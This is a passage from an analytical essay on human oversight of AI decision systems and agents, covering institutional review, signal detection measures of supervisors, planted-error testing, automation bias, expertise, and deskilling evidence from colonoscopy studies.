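If a coding agent takes 200 steps in ten minutes, a person who spends 30 seconds checking each step would need 100 minutes, and the agent would lose most of its speed advantage. Checking only the finished program is quicker, but it may be too late if step 60 deleted a customer database. The agent could instead ask for approval before each risky step, but that works only if it recognises which steps are risky. Even then, a person who has approved 50 harmless requests will probably read the next one less carefully.

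Small error rates also add up. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, about 87% of 200-step tasks will contain at least one error. A supervisor who caught nine errors in ten, which would be very good, would still miss at least one error in about 18% of all tasks. This calculation exaggerates the danger somewhat, because many errors are harmless and agents can correct some of their own. But an agent may also build its later steps on an early mistake, and then the supervisor has to trace the problem back through work that looks consistent.

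Oversight in advance, in Baum and Laux's sense, is more promising here. A company can deny the agent access to the customer database, which protects the data even if nobody is watching. A person still has to exercise judgement, but only once and without time pressure.

### What the sceptics would put in its place

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency has to justify using an algorithm before it does so. He does not want algorithms to run without people.

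The agency would first check whether the use is acceptable, since Green would ban some uses outright. It would then consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can decide with little or no human input, and Green warns that too much input could make the decisions worse. In the remaining cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

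An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to test the combination. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, then with the professionals who would do the job, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. The benefits office would have to show that its officials catch wrongful refusals before relying on them to do so.

The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Green's model is a 2018 rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report and get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology.

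Laux also looks to institutions but concentrates on designing the supervisors' roles. He argues that supervisors may lack competence or have bad incentives, whether they influence a decision as it is made or correct it afterwards. He borrows the idea of *institutionalised distrust* from democratic theory. Democracies build in safeguards against officials who fail or abuse their power, which is partly why citizens can reasonably trust them.

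Laux derives six principles for human oversight: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. In a benefits office, these could mean that officials give reasons for their decisions, hold the oversight job for a fixed term and decide difficult cases together. A separate body could hear complaints, families could go to court, and the office could publish its error rates. Laux developed the principles mainly for public institutions, and a private bank might find some of them harder to justify to its shareholders.

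Drawing on a Joint Research Centre experiment, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI biases and continuously monitors the decisions people make with AI.

### How well the objections to scepticism hold up

Institutional review also relies on people. Those who design Green's experiments, interpret the results and vote on the plan may be no better at judging an algorithm than the official who oversees it. Laux accepts that reviewers, too, can be incompetent or badly motivated.

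Still, a reviewer with a month and 10,000 past decisions has an easier task than an official with six minutes and one file, because some faults show up only as patterns. Institutional review therefore avoids the problems of speed and attention, but not the problem of incentives, since an agency that has already paid for a system will want it to pass. Institutional review has also been argued for more than it has been tested, and sceptics who favour it should have to meet the standard of evidence they set for individual supervisors.

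Another objection, and the one the evidence supports best, is that averages hide the cases in which people help. Vaccaro and colleagues found gains where people were better than the AI at the task, and Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Human oversight therefore does not fail everywhere, but an organisation cannot assume that it will work in its own case.

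Finally, defenders of oversight argue that failure depends on conditions that can be changed, such as the four that Sterz and colleagues describe. The Polish advisers might have done better with fewer cases and permission to override. Green acknowledges that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can improve results. He also cites evidence that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Changing the conditions can therefore help, but this evidence doesn't show that it would help enough, especially when the system is much better at the task than its supervisor.

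Some critics of current policy want to keep human oversight. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, defends it as a necessary safeguard but argues that the present version makes problematic assumptions about human judgement and institutional responsibility. Green would presume that a supervisor is ineffective until the agency shows otherwise. Defenders of oversight have little reason to reject that rule, because if better conditions make supervisors effective, a trial should be able to show it.

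## Whether oversight can be tested the same way everywhere

In a trial of the officials in the benefits office, the share of cases they get right would be a poor way to score them. If 5% of the system's refusals are wrong, an official who accepts every refusal unread is right 95% of the time. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, call the success rate of the strategy that takes the least effort, such as copying the AI's answer, the *AI floor*. In their model, the floor multiplies the information a test question gives about a person by 1 − (floor ÷ the person's chance of success). For an official who gets 97% right against a floor of 95%, that factor is about 0.02, so the score is almost entirely a measure of the software.

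### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Signal detection theory* avoids this problem by scoring people separately on wrong outputs and right ones. Psychologists first used it to study how people decide whether they have heard a faint tone. In oversight, the signal is a system error. An official's review of a refusal can end in four ways.

| | The refusal is wrong | The refusal is right |
|---|---|---|
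| The official objects | Hit | False alarm |
| The official accepts it | Miss | Correct acceptance |

The *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor objects to, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that they object to.

The theory assumes that every output gives the supervisor some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give more of it on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the supervisor objects when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how far apart right and wrong outputs look to the supervisor. *Response bias*, written c, is how much evidence the supervisor wants before objecting. If the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, both come straight from the two rates:

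*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]*

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A supervisor with a d′ of 0 objects to right and wrong outputs equally often. c is positive for a supervisor who is reluctant to object and negative for one who objects readily, although some researchers reverse the signs. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, uses a negative c for someone who tends to accept advice.

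Suppose two officials each review 100 wrong refusals and 100 right ones. The first objects to 44 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones, and the second objects to 90 and 56. Both make 134 correct calls out of 200, and both have a d′ of 1.13. But c is 0.72 for the first official, who is cautious, and −0.72 for the second, who is suspicious, so they need opposite advice. If accuracy rises after a training course, the officials may have become better at recognising errors or only more suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains that a single accuracy score cannot distinguish the two.

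### Twelve experts and 26 planted errors

The cautious official's figures come from an experiment by Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), reported in *EduPanel*. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten criteria, first alone and then after seeing the AI's scores and reasons. They also rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with each AI score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away on a five-point scale. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them about the planted errors.

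If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. Pooled over all 12 experts, these rates give a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72. The experts could tell correct outputs from errors to some extent, but they needed a lot of evidence before objecting. The assumption of two normal curves holds up fairly well here. A d′ of 1.13 implies that a correct output would get more agreement than a planted error 79% of the time, close to the measured 77%.

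The table applies the same two rates to 1,000 outputs, at two different base rates of errors.

| Per 1,000 outputs | 5% are wrong | 0.5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 22 | about 2 |
| Errors missed | 28 | about 3 |
| False alarms | 95 | about 100 |
| Correct acceptances | 855 | about 895 |
| Share of objections that are justified | 19% | 2% |

If 5% of 1,000 outputs are wrong and every objection takes effect, 123 results would be wrong (28 misses and 95 false alarms), compared with 50 from the system alone. If 0.5% are wrong, only about one objection in 46 is justified, even though the supervisor is just as skilled. A colleague who had to follow up each objection would soon stop taking them seriously. This is part of why very reliable aids, which Rieger and colleagues study, are so hard to supervise.

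Experts who noticed an error often kept their own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct output. An expert whose original score was right should keep it after spotting a bad AI score. In the benefits office, however, an official who doubts a refusal but leaves it in place has not helped the family, so a test there has to record what officials do as well as what they notice.

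### Unfair outputs need a standard first

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed signal detection theory as a framework for human oversight, using "error" to cover both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Inaccuracy is easier to test for, because a later scan or laboratory test, for example, can often show whether a diagnosis was right. Testers can count hits and false alarms for unfairness only after someone has chosen a standard for which outputs are unfair.

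In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, the provider of a hiring tool declares that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the shortlist is unfair by the provider's standard. The supervisor may still judge it fair, and EU non-discrimination law has so far relied less on statistics than on context.

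With groups this small, the standard also leaves no room for chance, because if four men get an interview, at least four women must too. In the United States, this standard is called the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. They call it a crude test that will often flag practices that don't need further scrutiny and pass others that do.

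A supervisor's objection to the shortlist counts as a hit under the 80% standard. If the standard is instead whether equally qualified applicants were treated equally, the same objection could count as a false alarm. The supervisor's measured d′ would then change even though their behaviour had not.

Researchers can get around this in a laboratory by setting the standard themselves. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, taught people a rule for deciding from three performance scores who deserved a pay rise. Participants then reviewed a company's decisions and flagged any that might be biased. The researchers counted decisions that broke the rule as biased. Participants were much readier to suspect bias when a decision harmed the employee, but harm had only a small effect on how well they could tell biased decisions from sound ones. A further study traced the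 change in readiness to what participants regarded as a fair standard, so even people who had just learned the rule seem to have applied it differently when a decision harmed someone.

### How many wrong outputs a test needs

Once there is a standard, the next problem is finding enough errors. Estimating a catch rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a true rate near 50%, takes

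*1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96 wrong outputs.*

If 1% of the system's outputs are wrong, a test that needs 96 errors has to cover about 9,600 cases. At six minutes per case, one official would need 128 working days to check them. Someone else would have to check all 9,600 even more carefully to find out which ones were wrong. If the unfairness shows only across a whole shortlist, the test needs 96 unfair shortlists.

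Ten points is also a wide margin for a demanding pass mark. In the hypothetical emergency department where 5% of scans show bleeding, the radiologist had to catch 85% of the bleeds that the software missed. Estimating a rate of 85% to within five points takes about 196 such bleeds, and the software misses a bleed in only about seven of every 1,000 scans, so the hospital would need nearly 30,000 scans.

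Testing more supervisors on the same errors solves only part of the problem. The EduPanel experiment produced 312 judgements, but all were of the same 26 planted errors. If those errors happened to be unusually easy, testing a hundred more experts on them would not have revealed it. With 26 errors, any one expert's score also has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way, which is too rough for deciding who may do the job. Peh and colleagues cite research on performance tests in which a person's score depended heavily on the particular tasks they got. The 96 errors should therefore cover different kinds of mistakes.

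The formula can also fail when a test is very small. A supervisor who catches ten errors out of ten has a hit rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. This makes d′ finite, but with so few errors the correction has a large effect on its value.

### Planted errors and their drawbacks

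Testers can reduce the number of cases they need by planting errors. A tester who makes one output in 20 wrong needs about 1,920 cases instead of 9,600, and knows from the start which ones are wrong. Airport security already does this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of bags. *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator (ICO), lists a version of the method, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as an option for checking that human review is meaningful.

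Planting errors in a test makes them more common than in normal work. A supervisor who sees an error in one of every 20 cases will probably look harder and object more readily than one who sees an error in one of every 200, so the test is likely to overstate everyday performance. In theory, d′, which measures how well the supervisor distinguishes errors from correct decisions, is a better guide to normal work than the hit rate because it stays the same when only the supervisor's threshold for objecting changes. But d′ from the test is not a reliable guide either if boredom has stopped the supervisor from looking at cases in normal work.

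The result also depends on which errors the tester plants. In the EduPanel experiment, the experts caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. An employer who wanted a good result could nearly double the catch rate by planting four-point errors instead of two-point ones. Dong and colleagues had also removed 8 of their original 34 planted errors because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. This made the test fairer to the experts but less like real work, which includes such hard cases.

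The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student exercise with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that an AI had given the mark and others that a colleague had. They could also see which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark, which was either 8 or 2. When 5 was too harsh, teachers who read that an AI had given it chose marks 22% further from the fair one than teachers who read that a colleague had. When 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. A test that used only lenient marks would therefore not have detected the extra deference to the AI.

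Testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and new kinds may do the most damage. They also have to keep planted errors from hurting anyone. The benefits office could stop a planted refusal before the letter goes out, because the decision can wait, but nobody should plant a wrong dose in a working insulin pump. That test should be run in a simulator, where people know they are being watched. Staff who know about planted errors may also mistake a real failure for a drill.

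### Checklists and experiments as tests of compliance

An auditor can avoid all this by using a checklist. In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues give sample items taken directly from Article 14 of the AI Act: the supervisor has been made aware of the tendency to overtrust AI, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. An auditor could check these in an afternoon in any sector. Yet the benefits office that allowed a minute and a half per decision would pass every item. Adding a limit on the number of cases per day would catch it, but auditors could keep adding such items indefinitely, and the more specific the items become, the less they apply to other sectors.

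The alternative is an experiment in which supervisors monitor the system for a set period. Testers record whether the supervisors detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the decisions they should. Testers can also compare two ways of organising the work. These experiments produce real evidence, but they are difficult to run, especially for small companies. They require people trained in psychology or a similar field, and the organisation may have to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. A reliable conclusion can take several experiments, and the results may not hold in another setting.

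Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. That condition seems too weak, since the benefits office would get a clear but wrong result from the checklist and so would not run an experiment. It would make more sense to require an experiment wherever a missed error could do serious harm, regardless of the checklist result.

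The Dutch data protection authority has tried a middle course. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), covers many sectors and consists largely of questions, such as whether the person reviewing a decision can get information that the algorithm lacks. The draft states that it "is not a checklist" and that the circumstances of each case are decisive. The final guidance also requires monitoring through metrics, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch data protection authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

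### Proving automation bias in court

Automation bias is harder to establish in court than in a laboratory. The AI Act requires providers to enable supervisors to remain aware of it, and awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, a supervisor's automation bias could serve as evidence that the provider or deployer had failed in its duty. But it takes many decisions to show a bias, and a court usually considers only one or a few. An official who accepted one wrong refusal may have been biased, but may also have lacked relevant knowledge or made a reasonable judgement that turned out badly.

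Repeating the office's work as an experiment after the event would probably cost too much. Researchers might develop a standard test for automation bias, but psychologists still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test, a well-known test of unconscious bias, predicts what people do. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions and the records. If time stamps show that an official accepted 200 refusals at eight-second intervals, an expert can doubt that the official read them, even if the expert doesn't know which ones were wrong.

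Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that calling a decision biased presupposes knowing what the unbiased decision would be. For many decisions, nobody knows this. The outcome of one legal procedure can only be checked by another legal procedure, so a test of how well judges oversee a sentencing tool would have no independent set of correct answers to compare against.

Even a low hit rate does not prove automation bias, because the supervisor might have missed the same errors without the system. Proof requires a comparison with people's unaided judgement. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison. In the study, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The AI was right in 90% of the first ten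 cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly as the AI got worse, but the accuracy of their final answers did, to 52% in the last ten cases. The wrong recommendations had evidently led some of them to abandon correct answers. A hospital could run such a comparison with its own staff, but a court could not make one from a single patient's file.

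Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty keeps up with the evidence. They regard testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible gold standard, but doubt that legislators or standards bodies will prescribe anything so costly for every high-risk system. Drafters could still take up the idea in prEN 18229-3, which has a heading on such tests.

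### Why an override rate shows little

Organisations often already know what share of outputs their supervisors override. This rate is easy to measure because nobody needs to know which outputs were wrong, but for the same reason it shows little about how many errors supervisors catch. In the table above, the supervisor objects to 11.7% of outputs when 5% are wrong and to 10.2% when 0.5% are wrong, although the number of errors caught falls from 22 to about two.

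An official who overrode 11.7% of the cases at random would have the same override rate as the supervisor in the first column. They would catch about six of the 50 errors and raise 111 false alarms. Managers can also change the rate without changing anyone's skill. In an example from the Dutch authority's draft, an intermediary that handles claims for insurers tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Reviewers who obeyed would override fewer refusals, regardless of how many refusals were wrong.

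A log that includes the reason for each override, as the ICO recommends, is more useful. A reviewer can use it to separate hits from false alarms. But the log contains no misses, so the organisation also has to check a random sample of the outputs that supervisors accepted. In the example where 5% of outputs are wrong, 28 of the 883 accepted outputs are errors, and a sample of 100 would contain about three. A sudden fall in the override rate may still be worth investigating, because it could mean that the system has improved or that people have stopped checking.

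### What carries over between sectors

Hit rates, false alarm rates, d′ and c mean the same thing in a bank as in a hospital, and sample sizes are calculated the same way. A general regulator could require every deployer of a high-risk system to report both rates with margins of error, without knowing anything about credit or radiology.

These measures work best when outputs arrive one at a time. The fallback user of an automated car watches a continuous process, so the tester has to decide what counts as one opportunity for a false alarm. A correct takeover is also still a failure if it comes two seconds too late. The measures also don't record whether anyone notices that a system is getting worse. In the heart-sound experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported the decline unprompted, and 18 did when researchers asked about changes in the system.

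A shared measure does not make scores from different sectors comparable. If one supervisor has a d′ of 1.13 on teaching videos and another has the same score on brain scans, we can't tell which is better, because the errors may differ in difficulty. The standard of correctness also differs between sectors, and in fields such as lending the right answer is often never known. Expert consensus is not always a reliable substitute. In one EduPanel video, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI detected the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

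The costs of each mistake have to come from the sector too, and they determine how suspicious a supervisor should be. In signal detection theory, the threshold that keeps total cost lowest is

*best c = ln[(share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′.*

If 5% of outputs are wrong, the EduPanel experts' c of 0.72 is best when a miss is about eight times as harmful as a false alarm. If 0.5% are wrong, it is best only when a miss is about 89 times as harmful. A benefits office might accept the first ratio, since a false alarm leads to a second look at a file and a miss deprives a family of its income. A hospital might consider a missed bleed far worse. No single target for c could suit both, even if their staff were equally good at recognising errors. Similarly, in the model in *Beyond AI advice*, a neutral bias is best when the person and the AI are about equally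 accurate, and a person should accept more advice when the AI is more accurate.

The law sets no standard for passing either, but Schlicker and colleagues propose two: people and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than people alone. In their own study, the choice of standard changes the result. In the first ten cases, participants were right about 81% of the time, which was worse than the AI's 90%. In the later cases, they did better than the failing AI but worse than people working unaided. A hospital whose doctors could easily work without the software might require that they never do worse with it. A bank that would otherwise let the software decide alone has more reason to check whether its staff improve on the software's decisions.

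## How the supervisor's expertise and background affect oversight

The AI Act requires competent supervisors but leaves open what they should be competent in. A radiologist who has worked with a bleed detector for years has at least four things that people call expertise:

- *Subject knowledge.* They know what bleeding in the brain looks like.
- *System knowledge.* They know which mistakes this software tends to make, such as flagging harmless calcium deposits.
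- *Supervisory practice.* They have learned when to look closely at a tool that is usually right, and when to step in.
- *Standing.* They have a licence and a reputation, so colleagues accept it when they overrule the software.

If this radiologist took a job overseeing a bank's lending software, their subject knowledge would be nearly useless, and their system knowledge would help only if the bank's software made similar mistakes. Some of their practice might carry over. Their medical licence would give them no authority over loans, although their new colleagues might still defer to a doctor.

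### Knowledge of the subject

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray and diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

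Radiologists were better than the other physicians at recognising wrong advice. They rated it about a full point lower than right advice, while the other physicians rated it only about 0.4 points lower. Specialist training made people more accurate with either kind of advice, but it did not reduce the harm from wrong advice. Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other physicians' accuracy was about 38 points lower. Among radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis in both of the cases with wrong advice, compared with 42% of the others. The published figures imply that radiologists overcame wrong advice about half the time and the other physicians about 38% of the time.

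Gaube and colleagues describe the physicians who failed to overcome wrong advice both times as susceptible to bad advice. But each person saw only two cases with wrong advice, so chance could explain most of these double failures. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of overcoming wrong advice, a quarter of them would fail twice, which is close to the 28% observed. A hospital could not use a test this short to choose its supervisors.

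The radiologists also rated advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, but they followed it just as much. Specialists who say they distrust AI may therefore be no less likely to follow its incorrect advice.

Experience within a speciality seems to give more protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives results by experience level for the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cited, in which the AI system was simulated. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers, who still got most of these cases wrong. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, a much higher error rate than that of software in clinical use, so the experiment is better evidence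 of the direction of the effect than of its size in a real clinic.

People with less subject knowledge may gain more from good advice. In Gaube, Suresh and colleagues' *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), all the advice was correct, and some of it came with marks on the X-ray showing where the problem was. The marks improved the accuracy of physicians from other specialities by 5.7% and that of radiologists by 3.4%. Only the first gain was statistically significant, but the two gains are too close to show that the groups differ. Because participants could have done well by accepting all the advice, the experiment does not show who would notice a mistake.

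Subject knowledge also affects how people's trust changes. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) asked 116 people to review a simulated AI system's identifications of insects and other arthropods in 40 pictures, 21 of which it got wrong. Novices kept trusting the system whether its mistakes came first or last, because they often could not recognise them. People who had studied entomology lowered their trust when mistakes appeared after a good start, but those who saw the mistakes first trusted the system less on average. A knowledgeable supervisor can adjust to how well a system performs, but may keep distrusting one that made early mistakes long after its provider has fixed the problem.

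### Experts and novices checking an AI agent's analysis

People overseeing an AI agent may have to find a mistake in pages of work, rather than check a single answer such as a diagnosis. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, a study from October, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to complete a data-science task with a coding agent. The researchers classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on the participants' ratings of their own experience and skills. The novices were designers, product managers and software engineers.

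The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The trap was that the data did not record who had left, as stated in the instructions. On its own, the agent invented a substitute for the missing information and then predicted it from the same data used to create it. For example, an agent might label everyone who attends few meetings as a leaver and then find that attending few meetings predicts leaving. The resulting model looks at least 90% accurate but provides no information about who will actually leave.

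| Average result | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the work afterwards | 51% | 22% |
| Validity of the analysis | 59% | 50% |
| People who built a model and missed the trap | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

The experts understood the work better, but the novices' analyses were about 15 percentage points more complete. Most people in both groups missed the trap. The experts did slightly better on it, but they would have done worse than the novices if one more expert had missed it.

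How people worked may have mattered as much as what they knew. Those who stayed more involved understood more and finished less. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding, and the low-scoring experts had left most of the work to the agent. One of them handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. A tight deadline could therefore remove much of the benefit of appointing experts, because it encourages them to skip the checks their expertise makes possible.

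Novices also judged their own role less accurately. Seven of the 12 were less involved than they had said they usually were, and none was more involved. The unfamiliar task could explain some of this. Still, an employer who asks staff how closely they supervise an agent may get the least reliable answers from those who know the subject least.

Ma and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating, which seems right for 20 people from one company doing one task.

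### Knowledge of the system

Many organisations respond to such results by offering AI training. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Some received suggestions from a language model that contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. The course evidently did not fully protect them from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it may still have helped.

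A general course also differs from practice with one system's mistakes. In their 2021 paper, Gaube and colleagues suggest showing new users a library of cases that demonstrate a system's strengths and weaknesses, but they consider how best to do this an open question. In the 2023 experiment, physicians who rated their knowledge of AI higher made more accurate diagnoses. This result is hard to interpret because all the advice was correct, and people who feel comfortable with AI may have been more willing to follow it.

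Knowledge of a system is useful wherever that system is used, so organisations in different sectors could share training on a general-purpose assistant. But this knowledge can go out of date quickly, because an update may remove familiar errors and introduce new ones.

### Practice at supervising

The most detailed figures on practice come from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers users of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

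The experienced users had partly moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Anthropic takes their interruptions as a sign that they were still actively monitoring the agent. This is plausible, since someone who had stopped paying attention would rarely interrupt. But some of the increase in interruptions may come from the change in settings. With approvals turned off, users have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action they could otherwise have refused, so they may not have stopped it more often overall.

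Anthropic mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and new users may approve each action only because they have not changed the default. There may also be a selection effect, because people who found the agent unreliable probably gave up long before their 750th session.

Users interrupt agents for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions across all users, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If those proportions also hold for experienced users, they supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

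These figures don't show how many errors the users missed, so, like override rates, they cannot distinguish better supervision from a different style of supervision. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions actually fell, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent itself was improving, so this doesn't prove that less intervention is better, but it does show that more intervention is not necessarily a sign of progress. A proper test would plant the same faults in work supervised by new and experienced users and count how many each group caught.

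Anthropic uses its findings to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, although the experienced users' behaviour suggests that many people find such approvals tedious.

It is uncertain how far this kind of practice carries over to other fields. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to oversee because people can test it before releasing it. Where checking an output takes the same expertise as producing it, supervisors may move away from step-by-step approval more slowly or in a different way. An experienced supervisor of coding agents who moved to a clinic might keep the habit of stepping in early, but could not test a diagnosis by running it as they would code.

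### Professional standing

Supervisors need authority to act on what they notice. In Poland, some managers banned employment advisers from overriding the system's classifications, so those advisers could not have helped a wrongly classified job seeker, however well they understood the case.

A supervisor may also be cautious about disagreeing with an AI system. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), a collection of expert reactions, the computer scientist Allan Tucker suggests that professionals who might have to defend overruling an AI system may see agreeing as less risky. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable either way, for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. Neither source measures how often these incentives change a doctor's decision.

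Formal authority doesn't carry over when a supervisor moves to another field, but it is the easiest of the four to replace, since an employer needs only a day to give someone the power to stop a system. Informal authority may carry over too easily.

### Confidence outside one's own field

Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that experts can do worse than novices on problems that resemble familiar ones but have different causes. A novice feels unsure and slows down, while an expert recognises what looks like a known pattern and feels no doubt. Other people's respect for the expert helps sustain that confidence. Thinking harder may not help, because the expert is reasoning with the wrong model. Mars expects the problem to be worst when two fields share a vocabulary, when people want an immediate answer and when feedback comes late.

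In lending, experience with one type of loan could easily mislead a supervisor who oversees another. An experienced mortgage officer who starts overseeing software for small-business loans might treat a sharp fall in an applicant's income as a warning, even though a seaside hotel's income may fall simply because it is winter. If the officer refused the loan for that reason, they would probably never learn of the mistake, as with other wrongful refusals.

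The paper contains no new experiments, so its claim that experts reliably do worse in such cases is still a hypothesis. Among other findings, it cites Philip Tetlock's 20-year study of political and economic forecasts, in which more prominent experts did worse than less famous ones. That evidence is more about fame and overconfidence than about moving between fields. Even so, an employer would be wise to test an expert who moves to a neighbouring field as if they were new to the job.

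### Loss of skill

Experts may also lose some of their skill by relying on the system they oversee. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years. In late 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

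In roughly the three months before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the software. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, detection fell at all four clinics, by very different amounts.

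The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so something else may have caused the fall. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with the software, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also mentions possible changes in how the clinics worked and doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months.

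The fall may also have mattered less to patients than it first appears. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy as before. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second, although these numbers are too small to show a change.

Lack of practice, Bainbridge's explanation for fading skills, doesn't fit this case well because the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without the software in the second period. A change of habit seems more likely. A doctor who is used to marks on the screen may search less actively when working without them. If so, the common advice to keep practising without the system might not be enough.

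A newer trial suggests that any such loss may be temporary. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. The experienced doctors had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the others between 100 and 1,000.

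| Colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more | Before | With the software | After its removal |
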